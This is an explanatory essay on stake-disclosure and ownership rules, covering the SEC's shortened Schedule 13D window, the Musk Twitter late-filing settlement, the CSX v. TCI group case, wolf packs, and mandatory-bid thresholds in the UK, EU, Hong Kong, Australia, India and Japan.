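Stake reports are easy to confuse with company-ownership registers, which also use the phrase "beneficial ownership." Investors file stake reports on public companies so that the market knows about possible changes of control. Ownership registers mostly cover private companies, which file the information themselves. Governments set up these registers to make it harder to launder money, evade tax or hide assets behind shell companies. Anyone can search the British register of people with significant control. In the EU, the Court of Justice ended general public access to such registers in 2022 because it intruded too far on the owners' privacy.

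The United States passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a register of company owners. From January 2024, most small companies had to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, who owned at least 25 percent of them or had substantial control over them. The register was closed to the public and served mainly law enforcement. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to file. Businesses challenged the law in several courts, and judges suspended and revived the filing requirement more than once during the winter of 2024–25.

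In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners. Under that rule, a Delaware shell company could own 4.9 percent of the pump company without appearing in either system. At just over 5 percent, it would have to file a Schedule 13D naming the people who control it, unless it qualified for the short form.

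## What investors do before they must disclose

An investor who crosses a disclosure threshold has a set time to report it, called the filing window, and can keep buying shares unannounced until the window closes. In 2011, when the American window was still ten days, Martin Lipton's law firm asked the SEC to cut it to one day. The firm argued that computerized trading now let investors build large stakes before anyone knew about them, and cited a few recent examples.

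### How much they buy after passing 5 percent

In *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors*, Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues (2013) checked that argument against about 2,000 filings made between 1994 and 2007 by activist hedge funds, which are private funds that buy stakes in companies and then press for changes. The median disclosed stake was 6.3 percent, and three quarters of the stakes were 8.8 percent or less. In the pump company, a holder with 6.3 percent would still need 45.5 percent of the other votes cast to win, if three quarters of the other shares were voted. One filing in twenty disclosed more than about 21 percent, so some funds did build large stakes before disclosing them, but the typical stake did not grow over the period.

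Over 40 percent of the funds took eight to ten days to file, but they disclosed a median stake of 6.2 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for funds that filed within a day. Buying seems to have been heaviest at the start of the filing window. On the day a fund crossed 5 percent, trading in the company's shares was about 400 percent above normal, and it was still high the next day. Bebchuk and colleagues suggested that a fund may cross the threshold when it finds somebody who wants to sell a large block. They concluded that cutting the window by 60 percent would reduce the number of shares bought during it by much less than 60 percent.

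Total trading volume is an indirect measure, since it includes everyone's trades. For its 2023 rule, the SEC could instead use the trades that investors list on Schedule 13D, and its staff collected 15,724 initial filings from 2011 to 2021. About 80 percent reflected corporate actions and other off-market transfers, such as a merger, a private sale of new shares or a grant of stock to an executive. Most of these involved one or two transfers on or near the crossing day, so a shorter window would hardly affect them.

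The other 20 percent mostly came from investors who had built a stake through a series of market purchases. The staff had 2,370 filings left after removing late filings, duplicates and filings that reported no stake. In about 80 percent of these, the investor had bought its whole reported stake within five business days of crossing 5 percent. Only 3 percent of investors bought a tenth or more of their stake after those five days, and fewer than 1 percent bought a quarter or more. The investors' own buying peaked on the crossing day, as Bebchuk and colleagues had inferred, but so did unusual trading by other people, so the funds caused only part of the earlier surge.

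The new deadline changes little for a patient buyer. The pump company's buyer, who buys 100,000 shares a day, loses three days of trading, or 0.3 percent of the company. Buyers in a hurry lose more, and SEC staff found that the best-known activists were overrepresented among them. These activists made 44 percent of the filings in which a tenth or more of the stake was bought after the first five business days, compared with 30 percent of those in which the buying was finished by then.

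All of these investors had a ten-day deadline, so their filings are weak evidence of what they would do with less time. A buyer who finished buying on the eighth day might now finish on the fifth, settle for a smaller stake or abandon the plan.

### Who notices the buying

Activists try to trade without attracting attention. According to the SEC's summary of *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (2015), Pierre Collin-Dufresne and Vyacheslav Fos found that trading was cheaper on the days when activists bought. Activists chose days when shares were easy to trade, and they placed standing offers to buy at a set price, which made trading easier for sellers. Dealers usually widen the gap between their buying and selling prices when they suspect that a buyer knows something they do not, so anyone using wider gaps to detect activists would have looked on the wrong days.

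*Trading Ahead of Barbarians' Arrival at the Gate* (Chabakauri, Fos and Jiang, 2024) argues that a company's executives have an advantage over other observers because they can rule out some explanations for trading in its shares. If buying of the pump company's shares suddenly picks up, an outsider may guess that someone expects good results. The finance director, who knows that the next results will be ordinary, can suspect that the buyer wants influence instead.

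The trading records fit this account. Over the 60 days before a Schedule 13D appeared, insiders bought shares at a rate about 15 percent above normal and sold at a rate about 37 percent below it. Their extra buying came on the same day as the activist's purchases and again three days later, when, for most of the period, the activist's trades settled and the ownership records changed. Insiders who hold on to their shares keep votes for a possible fight with the activist and profit if the price rises when the activist files. Chabakauri and colleagues argue that these trades do not break American insider-trading rules, because the activist's plan is not information that comes from the company.

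As a test, they separated companies that were about to report better-than-expected earnings from other companies. Insiders bought more on activists' trading days only at those other companies, where they had no good news of their own to trade on. This supports the idea that insiders were responding to the activist. Another possible explanation is that insiders who know good results are coming stay out of the market because buying then would be illegal, but this doesn't explain the timing of the purchases as easily.

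Companies can pay surveillance services, including units of Nasdaq and S&P Global, to look for trading patterns that suggest an activist is buying.

Other people seem to receive tips. Ryan Flugum and colleagues studied searches in EDGAR, the SEC's public filing database, and found unusual interest in target companies during the ten days before a Schedule 13D filing. According to the SEC, each institution tended to search ahead of one particular activist's filings. This suggests a leak, because an institution that was good at spotting likely targets should have been early for many activists, though it could also have studied one activist's habits closely. Marco Di Maggio and colleagues found that the best clients of an activist's broker bought more of the target's shares before the filing than other institutions did.

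Before an investor must disclose its stake, executives, brokers' favored clients and some institutions may learn or guess that someone is buying a large number of shares, while ordinary shareholders who sell during that time see only the share price.

### What the sellers lose

The SEC tried to estimate this inequality in dollars. Its staff looked at the days between the new five-day deadline and each investor's actual filing date. For each day, they subtracted the investor's own purchases from the trading volume above the normal level. They treated the remainder as purchases by "informed bystanders", people who knew that a filing was coming. They then multiplied those shares by the price rise, relative to the market, from that day to the day after the filing.

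Suppose 500,000 of the pump company's shares trade on a day when 400,000 would be normal, and the investor buys 60,000 of them. That leaves 40,000 shares above normal volume that the investor did not buy. If the price rises from 10 to 10.30 when the filing appears, and the overall market stays flat, the people who sold those 40,000 shares have missed a gain of 12,000.

By this method, sellers lost about $49 million a year. About $23 million came from 54 campaigns a year in which the investor had finished buying by the fifth business day, an average of $425,000 per campaign. The other $26 million came from 41 campaigns a year in which the investor was still buying, an average of $640,000 per campaign.

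The SEC declined to call the $49 million a benefit of the new rule. The money had moved from some investors to others, so investors as a group were no poorer. Some of the extra trading may have come from people who reacted to the same news as the activist, and people who did know of the plan could buy earlier under a shorter deadline. The SEC presented the figure as a sign of unequal information that might make people less willing to trust the market and invest in it.

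The estimate also leaves out sales to the activist and counts only sales to bystanders. In its 2022 proposal, the SEC had suggested that everyone who sold during the window might be harmed. Critics replied that most of these sellers got a better price because the activist was buying, and that the activist had paid for the research behind the purchase. The SEC accepted much of this in the final rule and narrowed its estimate.

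The law professors Robert Bishop and Frank Partnoy, who criticize the rule, sorted trades by whether the buyer or the seller had initiated them. They found no significant excess of selling in the days before a filing, and so no sign of harm. The SEC answered that this method shows who was in a hurry to trade, not who had better information. The SEC is right, but its own method does not identify informed traders either.

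### The case for and against a shorter window

Faster disclosure helps people outside the buyer's circle. Shareholders can decide whether to sell knowing about the buyer's stake, and the board learns sooner that someone may want to replace it. For filings that used all ten days, the SEC found that shares rose about 3 percent more than the market between the new deadline and the day after the filing, so the information matters to investors. Filings about corporate actions produced almost no such rise, probably because other announcements had already made the event public.

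The objection to a shorter disclosure window is that finding a badly run company costs money, and activists earn it back mainly on shares bought before the price rises. Bebchuk and colleagues warned that a shorter window would reduce that profit and lead to fewer activists. They thought companies that no activist ever approaches could also suffer, because managers who feel safe may run them less carefully. They also worried that earlier notice would help boards use poison pills to stop activists from buying beyond a low threshold.

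Research on share prices partly supports the objection. Shares typically gain about 5 to 7 percent relative to the market around the time an activist appears, and several studies that followed companies for up to five years found no reversal on average. Some of the gain may come from activists choosing companies that would have recovered anyway, but the SEC concluded that activists' actions caused most of it.

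In a simple model, better management would add 100 million to the value of the pump company, and an activist can secretly buy at most a fraction *b* of the shares at the old price. Once the activist files, the price rises to the full new value, so later purchases earn nothing. The activist therefore gains *b* × 100 million, and the other shareholders get the rest. The activist goes ahead only if its gain covers the cost of research and campaigning, which varies evenly from 0 to 10 million across possible campaigns.

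If the activist can secretly buy 5 percent, it gains up to 5 million and goes ahead half the time. The other shareholders gain 95 million when it does, or 47.5 million on average. At 10 percent every campaign is worthwhile, and the others gain 90 million. Raising the limit to 15 percent adds no campaigns and reduces the others' gain to 85 million. The best limit for them is therefore 10 percent, where the most expensive campaign breaks even. In general, if costs are evenly spread and never exceed half of the total gain, the best limit equals the highest cost divided by the total gain.

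The disclosure threshold and the filing window together set *b* in practice. A regulator could therefore give the activist a similar reward by combining a low threshold with a long window or a higher threshold with a short one. But regulators cannot use the model to determine what the limit should be, because the costs of most campaigns cannot be observed. The model also assumes that every buyer will improve the company. If some buyers would use their votes to sell the company's factories cheaply to themselves, secrecy would help them too, and the best limit would be lower.

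The SEC's figures for sellers' losses cover only campaigns in which the investor filed later than the new deadline allows, which are the ones a shorter window might affect.

| | Finished buying within five business days | Still buying after that | Bought a tenth or more of the stake after that (part of the previous column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns a year | 173 | 42 | 7 |
| Average rise in share price around the filing, relative to the market | 5.7% | 8.1% | 17.2% |
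| Total gain in company value a year | $6.3 billion | $6.3 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Sellers' estimated losses to informed bystanders a year | $23 million | $26 million | $13 million |

Critics concluded that the rule would cost far more than it saved. If the shorter window prevented campaigns worth 1 percent of the $6.3 billion in the second column, the lost value would be $63 million, more than the $49 million that sellers were losing to bystanders. The SEC replied that the full $6.3 billion would be lost only if all 42 campaigns disappeared. It expected activists to adapt by buying faster, accepting smaller stakes or using cash-settled swaps.

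The SEC is probably right that most campaigns would survive, since even among the 42, the average investor bought only 6 percent of its stake after the fifth business day. Its point about swaps is less reassuring, because a tighter deadline for shares may push investors toward swaps, which they need not report while they own 5 percent or less of the shares.

Nobody has put a dollar value on the main benefits the SEC expected, which were more trust and cheaper trading. A theoretical study by Kerry Back and colleagues, which the SEC cites, found that a shorter filing window could make trading before the filing either easier or harder. Activism in Japan declined after the country tightened its reporting rules in 2006 and 2007, but poison pills were spreading and share prices were falling at the same time, so the rules may not have caused the decline.

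### Late filings and the Musk case

Some investors disclose after the deadline. In the sample of hedge funds that Bebchuk and colleagues studied, about 10 percent filed late even on a generous count of ten business days. More than 20 percent were late when counting calendar days, as the rule then required. The researchers urged the SEC to enforce the existing deadline before shortening it.

The SEC estimates that about 29 percent of initial Schedule 13D filings in 2022 were late. Between 2011 and 2021, about 11 percent of filings by investors who had bought on the market were late, compared with 34 percent of filings about corporate actions. Much of the lateness therefore concerned events that the market probably already knew about. The estimate of sellers' losses excludes late filings, so it misses the cases in which secrecy lasted longest.

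One such case involved Elon Musk, who began buying Twitter shares in early 2022. In a lawsuit filed in January 2025, the SEC accused him of disclosing his stake 11 days late, according to NTD's *Elon Musk Settles SEC Lawsuit Over Twitter Disclosures, $1.5 Million Fine Imposed* (2026). The SEC alleged that he bought $500 million of shares after the deadline and saved $150 million because the sellers did not know about his stake, according to Gerut's *Elon Musk’s judge has ‘significant misgivings’ about $1.5 million Twitter settlement* (2026). That saving is about three times the $49 million that the SEC estimated all sellers lost to bystanders in a year, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the $49 million excludes sales to the filer.

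Musk's attorney said that in December 2024 the SEC had asked for more than $200 million to settle, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million Over SEC Twitter Stake Case* (2026). In May 2026 the SEC agreed to settle for a $1.5 million penalty against a trust in Musk's name, which it added to the case. The trust also consented to an order not to break the reporting rule again, and it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026) also records the SEC's promise to drop the case against Musk personally once the court approved the settlement. The SEC withdrew its demand that he give up the $150 million.

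Judge Sparkle Sooknanan asked why the trust should pay when Musk was its only trustee and beneficiary. The SEC admitted it had never settled such a case with a trust alone. It defended the amount as a concession by the defendants that also reflected the risk and expense of appeals, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Defends Settlement With Musk After Judge Cites ‘Red Flags’* (2026). The penalty is the largest the SEC has obtained for a violation of this rule alone, according to Stanciuc's *Judge approves Musk’s $1.5m SEC Twitter settlement despite ‘red flags’* (2026). Sooknanan thought the comparison with other penalties was misleading because few late filers had allegedly saved so much. She approved the settlement on 8 July 2026 despite her misgivings, explaining that a court could reject such an agreement only on narrow grounds.

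The penalty equals 1 percent of the alleged saving. A buyer who expected the same treatment would gain by filing late, even if the SEC were certain to sue, as long as the saving exceeded the penalty and legal fees combined.

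## Investors who act together below the threshold

Investors who never cross 5 percent have no filing deadline. If several of them cooperate, they can together hold a large part of a company while each stays under the threshold. Suppose six funds each own 4.9 percent of the pump company, or 29.4 percent in all. If the other shareholders vote three quarters of their shares, the six funds need about 22 percent of the others' votes to win. One fund acting alone would need 46.6 percent.

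The Williams Act of 1968 added section 13(d)(3) to American securities law, which treats two or more persons who act as a group to acquire, hold or dispose of a company's shares as one person. The members must add up their holdings and file a disclosure if the total exceeds 5 percent, even if none of them owns more than 1 percent. Any purchase that a member makes after the group forms counts as the group's purchase. If a group holds more than 10 percent, its members may also have to hand the company any profit they make by buying and selling its shares within six months.

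It is much harder to say when people have acted as a group if nobody has signed anything.

### Two hedge funds and a railroad

The best-documented dispute over this question is *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP* (2008), which concerned swaps on CSX, one of the largest American railroads. The facts come from Judge Lewis Kaplan's opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York.

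The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), a hedge fund run by Christopher Hohn, believed CSX could earn far more with different policies and perhaps different managers. In October 2006 TCI began signing cash-settled swaps, which gave it the gains and losses on CSX shares but no votes. The swaps covered 8.8 percent of the company by the end of the year and 13.6 percent by mid-February 2007. TCI spread them among eight banks so that none would have to report holding more than 5 percent of the shares as a hedge. TCI told CSX about its position within weeks, but did not tell the market.

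A second hedge fund, 3G Capital, had invested in TCI through one of its own funds. 3G's head, Alexandre Behring, knew Hohn and wanted to learn from him how activists work. The table shows how 3G's trading in 2007 coincided with the two firms' contacts.

| Date in 2007 | Contact or event | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hohn tells Behring that TCI has an interest in CSX | 3G buys its first shares on 9 February and has 1.9% a week later |
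| About 13 February | Hohn and Behring speak | 3G stops buying later that month |
| 29 March | Snehal Amin, a partner at TCI, meets Behring | 3G resumes buying that day and has 4.4% by 17 April; TCI starts buying shares outright |
| August to mid-September | Hohn worries about new railroad regulation | 3G sells over 40% of its shares; TCI cuts its position slightly |
| 26 September | Amin and Behring meet again | 3G resumes buying that day |

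That autumn both firms looked for people to nominate to the CSX board. On 19 December they disclosed in a joint Schedule 13D that they had agreed to coordinate. Together they owned 8.3 percent outright and had swaps on about 12 percent more. They nominated candidates for five of the twelve board seats.

CSX sued in March 2008, arguing that the group had formed long before its filing. No document recorded an earlier agreement, and Hohn testified that he often began conversations with other funds by stating that they were not a group. Kaplan wrote that the law was concerned with "substance, not incantations and formalities." He compared a group to a conspiracy, which people rarely put in writing and which a court may infer from their conduct. He found that TCI and 3G had formed a group by 13 February 2007.

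The funds' best counterargument was that 3G had sold 40 percent of its shares while TCI sold very little. Kaplan answered that members of a cartel sometimes act alone too. His stronger point was that 3G had twice resumed buying on the same day as a meeting with TCI. He also disbelieved much of the funds' testimony, including their claims to have forgotten meetings.

The evidence for the February date is weaker. Part of it is an email in which Hohn mentioned heavy trading in CSX credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default, and then "our friend alex" of Brazil. Kaplan concluded that Hohn meant 3G's share purchases. But the exact date matters little for the shares the two funds owned outright. Together these passed 5 percent by 10 April, so even a group formed as late as 29 March would have had to file by 20 April, eight months before the funds did.

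### What the appeal court asked for

Kaplan also held that TCI had used its swaps to evade disclosure, and so counted as the beneficial owner of the banks' hedge shares. On appeal, in *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011), the three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed about the swaps and left that issue open. They considered only the shares that the funds owned outright.

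The appeals judges sent the case back because Kaplan had found only that TCI and 3G had formed a group "with respect to CSX securities" and coordinated their "activities". Two funds can plan a campaign together without coordinating their shareholdings, so the judges wanted a specific finding that TCI and 3G had combined to acquire, hold, vote or dispose of shares, and a date by which they had done so. The judges also vacated Kaplan's order against future violations and noted that CSX itself had publicly reported TCI's position on 18 April 2007, two days before a group filing would have been due.

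Activists welcomed the ruling. Goldstein (2011), co-founder of an activist investment firm, wrote in *CSX Decision Narrows Definition of Section 13(d) Groups* that anyone alleging a group would now have to prove coordinated purchases. This goes further than the ruling, which required the trial judge to consider coordinated holding and voting as well. Two funds that bought their shares separately could still become a group by agreeing to vote them together.

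### Why the funds kept their votes

CSX had asked Kaplan to stop the funds from voting, and he ruled on 11 June 2008, two weeks before the shareholders met. He thought the request could cover at most the 6.4 percent of CSX that the funds had bought while failing to disclose their group as required. If the other shareholders voted three quarters of their shares, losing the votes on that 6.4 percent would have meant the funds needed about 48 percent of the others' votes instead of about 44 percent.

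The judge wrote that he would have barred the votes if the law had allowed it. But the Supreme Court had required a company seeking such an order to show irreparable harm, and the appeal court had held that the harm normally ends once shareholders have the missing information in time to use it when they vote. The funds had filed that information six months before the meeting.

CSX (2008) announced that four of the funds' candidates had received more votes than four of its own, and that two of the four seats, including Hohn's, depended on the appeal over the 6.4 percent. In September the appeal court let the votes stand, and Progressive Railroading, a trade magazine, reported that all four winners would join the board. The judges published their reasons almost three years later. They thought barring the votes might also have hurt shareholders who knew all the facts and sided with the funds.

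This reasoning protects voters better than sellers. Anyone who sold CSX shares between April and December 2007 didn't know that two cooperating funds held more than 5 percent, and the later filing came too late to help them. The reasoning also gives funds little reason to file on time if they plan to disclose well before a vote, unless they fear action by the SEC. Kaplan left any penalty to the SEC and the Justice Department.

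### Whether a group needs an agreement

The statute refers to persons who "act as" a group, while the SEC's 1970s rule refers to persons who "agree" to act together. In 2022 the SEC proposed removing the "agree" wording so that nobody could read it as a definition. It also proposed that an investor who told others about its upcoming Schedule 13D filing to get them to buy would automatically form a group with those who bought on that information. An exemption would have covered shareholders who cooperated without seeking control, as long as none of them was obliged to take part.

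Supporters included Nasdaq, labor unions and Lipton's law firm, which denied that an institution would join a group just by listening to an activist and hinting at its vote. Opponents feared that ordinary conversations would become risky. Some argued that "act as a group" already implies an agreement and that courts had read it this way for decades. Several law professors raised free-speech concerns. The activist fund Pershing Square warned that people could become part of a group just by being given information. Another commenter asked how long someone told of a coming filing would have to stop buying if the filing never came.

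In 2023 the SEC dropped these changes and issued guidance on the existing law instead. Under the guidance, investors can form a group by acting in concert, even without an express agreement. There must still be some sign, such as an informal arrangement, of a common purpose to acquire, hold or dispose of shares. Similar behavior or chance contact is not enough by itself.

In the SEC's examples, shareholders do not form a group merely by discussing a company with each other or its managers, jointly submitting a non-binding proposal, talking to an activist who wants their support, or announcing how they will vote. Irrevocable proxies and voting agreements do suggest a group, and publishing campaign material jointly with an activist may too. An investor that privately tells others it will soon file a Schedule 13D, in order to get them to buy shares, may form a group with those who buy as a direct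 result.

The two sides disagreed less than their letters suggest. Elliott, a large activist fund that opposed the proposal, accepted that an agreement can be informal and unwritten, and Kaplan had needed only that principle to find against TCI and 3G. The remaining dispute was mostly about tipping, where a fund hears of a coming campaign and buys shares without promising anything. The guidance leaves courts to decide whether such a purchase is concerted action or a profitable trade.

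### British, European and Japanese rules

The UK Takeover Code, which governs bids for British public companies, treats people as acting in concert if they cooperate, under a formal or informal agreement or understanding, to obtain or consolidate control of a company or to frustrate a bid for it. The Code sets control at 30 percent of the votes and counts the shares of everyone in the "concert party" toward that figure. A party that reaches it must normally offer to buy out the other shareholders, which is a much heavier obligation than filing a disclosure form.

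The Code also presumes that people with obvious ties are acting in concert unless they show otherwise. This applies to a company and its parent, subsidiaries and directors, and to a fund manager and the funds it runs at its own discretion. Shareholders who vote the same way on a resolution are not normally a concert party. But if they call a meeting, or threaten to, in order to put their own candidates in control of the board, the Takeover Panel normally presumes that they and their supporters are acting in concert.

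The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, took another approach in 2013 with a list of permitted cooperation. Shareholders may discuss what to raise with a board and make joint representations to it. They may also jointly add items to a meeting's agenda and agree to vote the same way on a particular resolution, as long as neither step concerns board appointments. National regulators judge cooperation over appointments case by case. The list therefore gives investors more certainty on most subjects than on the votes that decide who controls the company.

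Japan's 5 percent rule adds together the shares of "joint holders," who have agreed to buy, sell or vote together. Asset managers complained that this discouraged them from approaching companies jointly. An amendment passed in 2024, which took effect in May 2026, exempts banks, asset managers and similar firms if they do not intend to make major proposals together and their agreement covers only particular votes, not continuing cooperation. The same reform expanded the presumption that holders with close ties, such as shared officers, are joint holders.

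### Wolf packs

Funds can also target the same company without the regular meetings that exposed TCI and 3G. In a "wolf pack," an activist builds a stake while other funds also buy shares, with no provable agreement between them. The activist gains allies who will probably vote for its candidates, and the other funds gain from the price rise that usually comes with a Schedule 13D filing, so neither side needs a promise from the other. For example, a fund that bought 3 million of the pump company's shares at 10 before the filing makes 2.1 million if the price rises 7 percent.

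Hohn's messages show how such a pack might start. In early 2007 he told a partner at the hedge fund Lone Pine to look at CSX, and told the head of another fund, Deccan Value Advisors, to buy it. Kaplan found that Hohn wanted like-minded investors to hold CSX shares, but he did not find that these funds had joined the group. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2014 that activists sometimes told a few favored investors about a campaign days or weeks in advance. The legal scholar John Coffee and the finance scholar Darius Palia, whom the SEC cites, regard the profits from such early trading as a transfer from the shareholders who sell.

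It is harder to know how common packs are or whether they change companies, because researchers can see trades but rarely conversations. The bursts of trading and early searches for filings described above are consistent with a leak but do not prove one. Marco Becht and colleagues studied 1,740 activist campaigns in 23 countries and found that almost a quarter involved more than one activist at the same company. Those campaigns earned much higher returns than campaigns by a single activist. Being more numerous may have helped the activists win, but the most promising targets would also attract several activists who had never spoken to each other.

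### Four cases

The cases below all concern the pump company. In the last three, the investors hold a combined 30 percent. If the other shareholders cast three quarters of their votes, the investors would need about 21 percent of those votes to win.

| Case | Combined stake | How strong is the proof of a group? |
|---|---|---|
| Two funds with 4.9% each sign a pact to vote together | 9.8% | Strong, once the pact comes to light |
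| An activist with 6% tells ten funds about its coming filing, and each buys 2.4% | 30% | Moderate, and dependent on messages and timing |
| Ten funds with 3% each read the same public letter and vote as it urges | 30% | None, without private contact |
| Ten funds with 3% each run the same voting software and never communicate | 30% | None under the present test |

When two funds have a written pact, the only difficulty is finding it. If courts accepted nothing less than a signed document, funds would stop signing pacts. TCI was already watching what it sent because "we cannot be in a group," according to a message in its files. If courts demanded proof of coordinated buying, as Goldstein hoped, the two funds could keep their pact secret as long as they had bought their shares independently. Asking for less proof would gain almost nothing when the pact is in writing.

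Suppose an activist with 6 percent of a company tells ten funds about its coming filing, and they buy another 24 percent. To treat them as a group under the SEC's guidance, someone would have to show that the activist told the funds in order to make them buy, and that they bought as a direct result. Emails may show the activist's purpose, but it is harder to show why the funds bought, because each can produce its own research on the company. If the law required a promise, the activist would report only its own 6 percent, even with another 24 percent in friendly hands. A rule requiring only that a fund had heard the news and bought would catch funds that had already decided to buy, and an activist could stop a rival from buying by telling it about the filing. In his comments on the 2022 proposal, the law professor Jeffrey Gordon suggested forbidding the activist to tip anyone between crossing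 5 percent and filing, so that a regulator would have to prove only the leak.

**The public letter.** The ten funds have exchanged nothing in private, and anyone else could have read the same letter. Treating them as a group would make each responsible for the trades of nine strangers. Activists might respond by publishing less, which would leave ordinary shareholders worse informed. Requiring stricter proof that a group exists would lose nothing unless the letter was a cover for private contact. Still, other shareholders cannot see that holders of 30 percent of the votes lean the same way. They can work out part of this from the holdings that large investment managers report each quarter, but those reports may appear up to 45 days after the quarter ends.

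These ten funds use the same voting software, but they have no common purpose and have never been in touch, so the present test does not cover them. Yet their votes may move together more reliably than those of funds with a pact. If each of the ten held 3 percent and voted by tossing a coin, the typical gap between their votes for and against would be about 9.5 percent of the company's shares (3 percent times the square root of ten). If one program decides for all of them, the gap is always 30 percent.

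A stricter standard would change nothing for the software users, who are already outside the rule. A looser one that treated investors who vote identically as a group would also cover index funds with similar policies and many clients of ISS. Those investors would have to add up their holdings, and some might no longer qualify for the short form, even though they had not coordinated their votes. The executive order of December 2025 raised a similar question about managers who follow the same proxy adviser.

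Another possibility is to ask who can change the program. If the ten funds let the software vote automatically, and its supplier can rewrite the voting policy without asking them, the supplier is arguably the beneficial owner of 30 percent of the company, and nobody would need to prove that the funds had formed a group. The argument weakens if each fund sets its own policy and checks the votes before they go out. It would not help if the funds ran copies of one AI model and the copies shared leanings that nobody had chosen or could readily adjust.

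## Mandatory bids and rules on creeping acquisitions

Shareholders learn from disclosure that a stranger holds 30 percent of the pump company, but their only way out is to sell on the exchange, where the price may already be falling. British and EU law also requires a holder who passes a set stake to make a mandatory bid, an offer for all the remaining shares. Under the UK Takeover Code, a concert party must make this offer on reaching 30 percent.

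### Rule 9 of the UK Takeover Code

Rule 9 of the UK Takeover Code requires a single buyer to offer to buy the remaining shares if its purchases take it to 30 percent of the votes, or if it already holds between 30 and 50 percent and buys more. For a holder in that range, even one extra share triggers the requirement, according to Roth, Hopt and Opalski (2024) in *Basic Issues Surrounding the TOD's Transposition*, a comparison of European takeover laws. A holder with more than 50 percent can buy more shares without making an offer. The offer must be in cash, or include a cash option, at no less than the highest price that the holder or anyone acting in concert with it paid in the previous twelve months.

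Suppose a buyer has 29.9 million of the pump company's 100 million shares and paid 12 for some of them ten months ago. The price is now 10. The buyer purchases another 0.2 million shares for 2 million, which takes it to 30.1 percent. It must then offer 12 for each of the other 69.9 million shares, or 838.8 million in total. Because of the earlier purchase at 12, that is 139.8 million more than the shares' market value of 699 million. If the buyer had waited until that purchase was more than a year old, and had paid no more than 10 since, it could have offered 10.

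The buyer can normally make the offer conditional only on ending up with more than half of the votes. It therefore needs acceptances for just over 19.9 million shares. If it gets fewer, the offer lapses and the buyer keeps its 30.1 percent. But because the offer is 20 percent above the market price, the buyer has to expect nearly everyone to accept and must have the money ready.

The Takeover Panel, which writes and enforces the Code, can excuse a holder from bidding. If the pump company buys back 4 million of its own shares, a holder of 29 million goes from 29 to 30.2 percent without doing anything. Wedlake Bell's *Navigating the Takeover Code* explains that the Panel normally waives the bid for such an "innocent bystander", unless the holder bought shares knowing that a buyback was likely. If the holder is a director, the other shareholders must approve the waiver. A similar vote, known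 as a whitewash, lets a company issue new shares to an investor who would otherwise have to bid.

The Takeover Panel's *Dual Class Share Structures, IPOs and Share Buybacks* (2025) applies the same approach to founders' shares with extra votes. Suppose 10 million of the pump company's shares carry ten votes each and belong to its founder. Someone with 32 million ordinary shares has 16.8 percent of the votes, but will have 32 percent when the founder's extra votes end. The Panel will normally excuse that person from making a bid too, or may do so if they sell enough shares to get back below the threshold.

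### Article 5 of the EU directive

The European Union modelled its *Directive 2004/25/EC on takeover bids* (2004) on the British Code. Under Article 5, a person whose purchases bring control must bid for all the other shares at an "equitable price", which is the highest price the person paid over a period that each member state sets at between six and twelve months. Germany chose six months, so the pump company's buyer could ignore its purchase at 12 there, and the same bid might cost 699 million. A national supervisor may also adjust the price in defined circumstances, such as market manipulation or the need to rescue the company.

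Article 5 leaves each member state to decide what percentage of the votes amounts to control. Roth and colleagues found that nearly all chose a figure between 30 percent and one third. Among the exceptions, Hungary lowers its threshold from 33 to 25 percent if no other shareholder has as much as 10 percent. Estonia's rule depends on whether the holder has actual control, and Spain and Denmark combine a percentage with a test of influence.

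A test of actual control identifies working control better than any fixed percentage does. Austria tried one in the 1990s but found it hard to enforce, because what counted as control differed between companies and changed over time within the same company. It later presumed control at a fixed stake. Poland's only threshold since 2022 has been 50 percent, although a holder with 49.9 percent loses a vote only if practically every other share is voted against it. A Polish buyer can therefore have working control for years before it must make a bid.

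### Buying slowly above the threshold

Some countries let a holder who is already above the threshold add a little at a time. A 2011 study for the European Commission, which Roth and colleagues cite, found allowances ranging from 0.05 percent of the votes in Ireland to 5 percent in Italy. Outside Europe, the best-known allowances are those of Hong Kong, Australia and India. Charltons' *The Hong Kong Code on Takeovers and Mergers* calls Hong Kong's the "creeper rule". The last column of the table assumes a holder who has had 31 percent for some time and buys as fast as the rule permits.

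| | Stake that triggers the rule | Purchases allowed above it without a bid | Shortest time from 31% to a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 30% | None until the holder passes 50% | Cannot be done |
| Hong Kong | 30% | 2 percentage points in 12 months | 9 years |
| Australia | 20% | 3 percentage points in 6 months | 3 years |
| India | 25% | 5 percentage points in a financial year | Just over 2 years |

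In Hong Kong and India, the allowance helps only shareholders already above the threshold, such as founders who had a large stake when the company listed. In Australia, anyone who has held at least 19 percent for six months can also use it to cross the 20 percent threshold. A buyer with 19.9 percent of the pump company could reach 49.9 percent in five years and a majority six months later, without making an offer to the other shareholders. India is more lenient in another way, because its mandatory offer has to cover only 26 percent of the shares.

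Supporters of these allowances argue that other shareholders have little left to protect. If three quarters of the other shares are voted, a holder of 31 percent needs only a fifth of those votes to win, so the move to 51 percent changes few results. A complete ban on further purchases would also remove a willing buyer from the market. Still, the last purchases end any chance of outvoting the holder, and the shareholders who sell along the way get nothing extra for giving up that chance.

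### Japan and Korea

Japan used to require a tender offer from anyone whose private purchases took them above one third of the votes, but ordinary buying on the exchange did not count. In 2021 an investment company called Asia Development Capital bought almost 40 percent of Tokyo Kikai, a maker of newspaper presses, largely through ordinary buying on the exchange. Under an amendment that took effect in May 2026, the threshold is 30 percent and purchases on the exchange count. The bidder can still offer to buy only some of the remaining shares. A holder with 29 percent of the pump company could offer to buy 6 million more shares, and if shareholders tendered 60 million, each would sell a tenth of what they had tendered.

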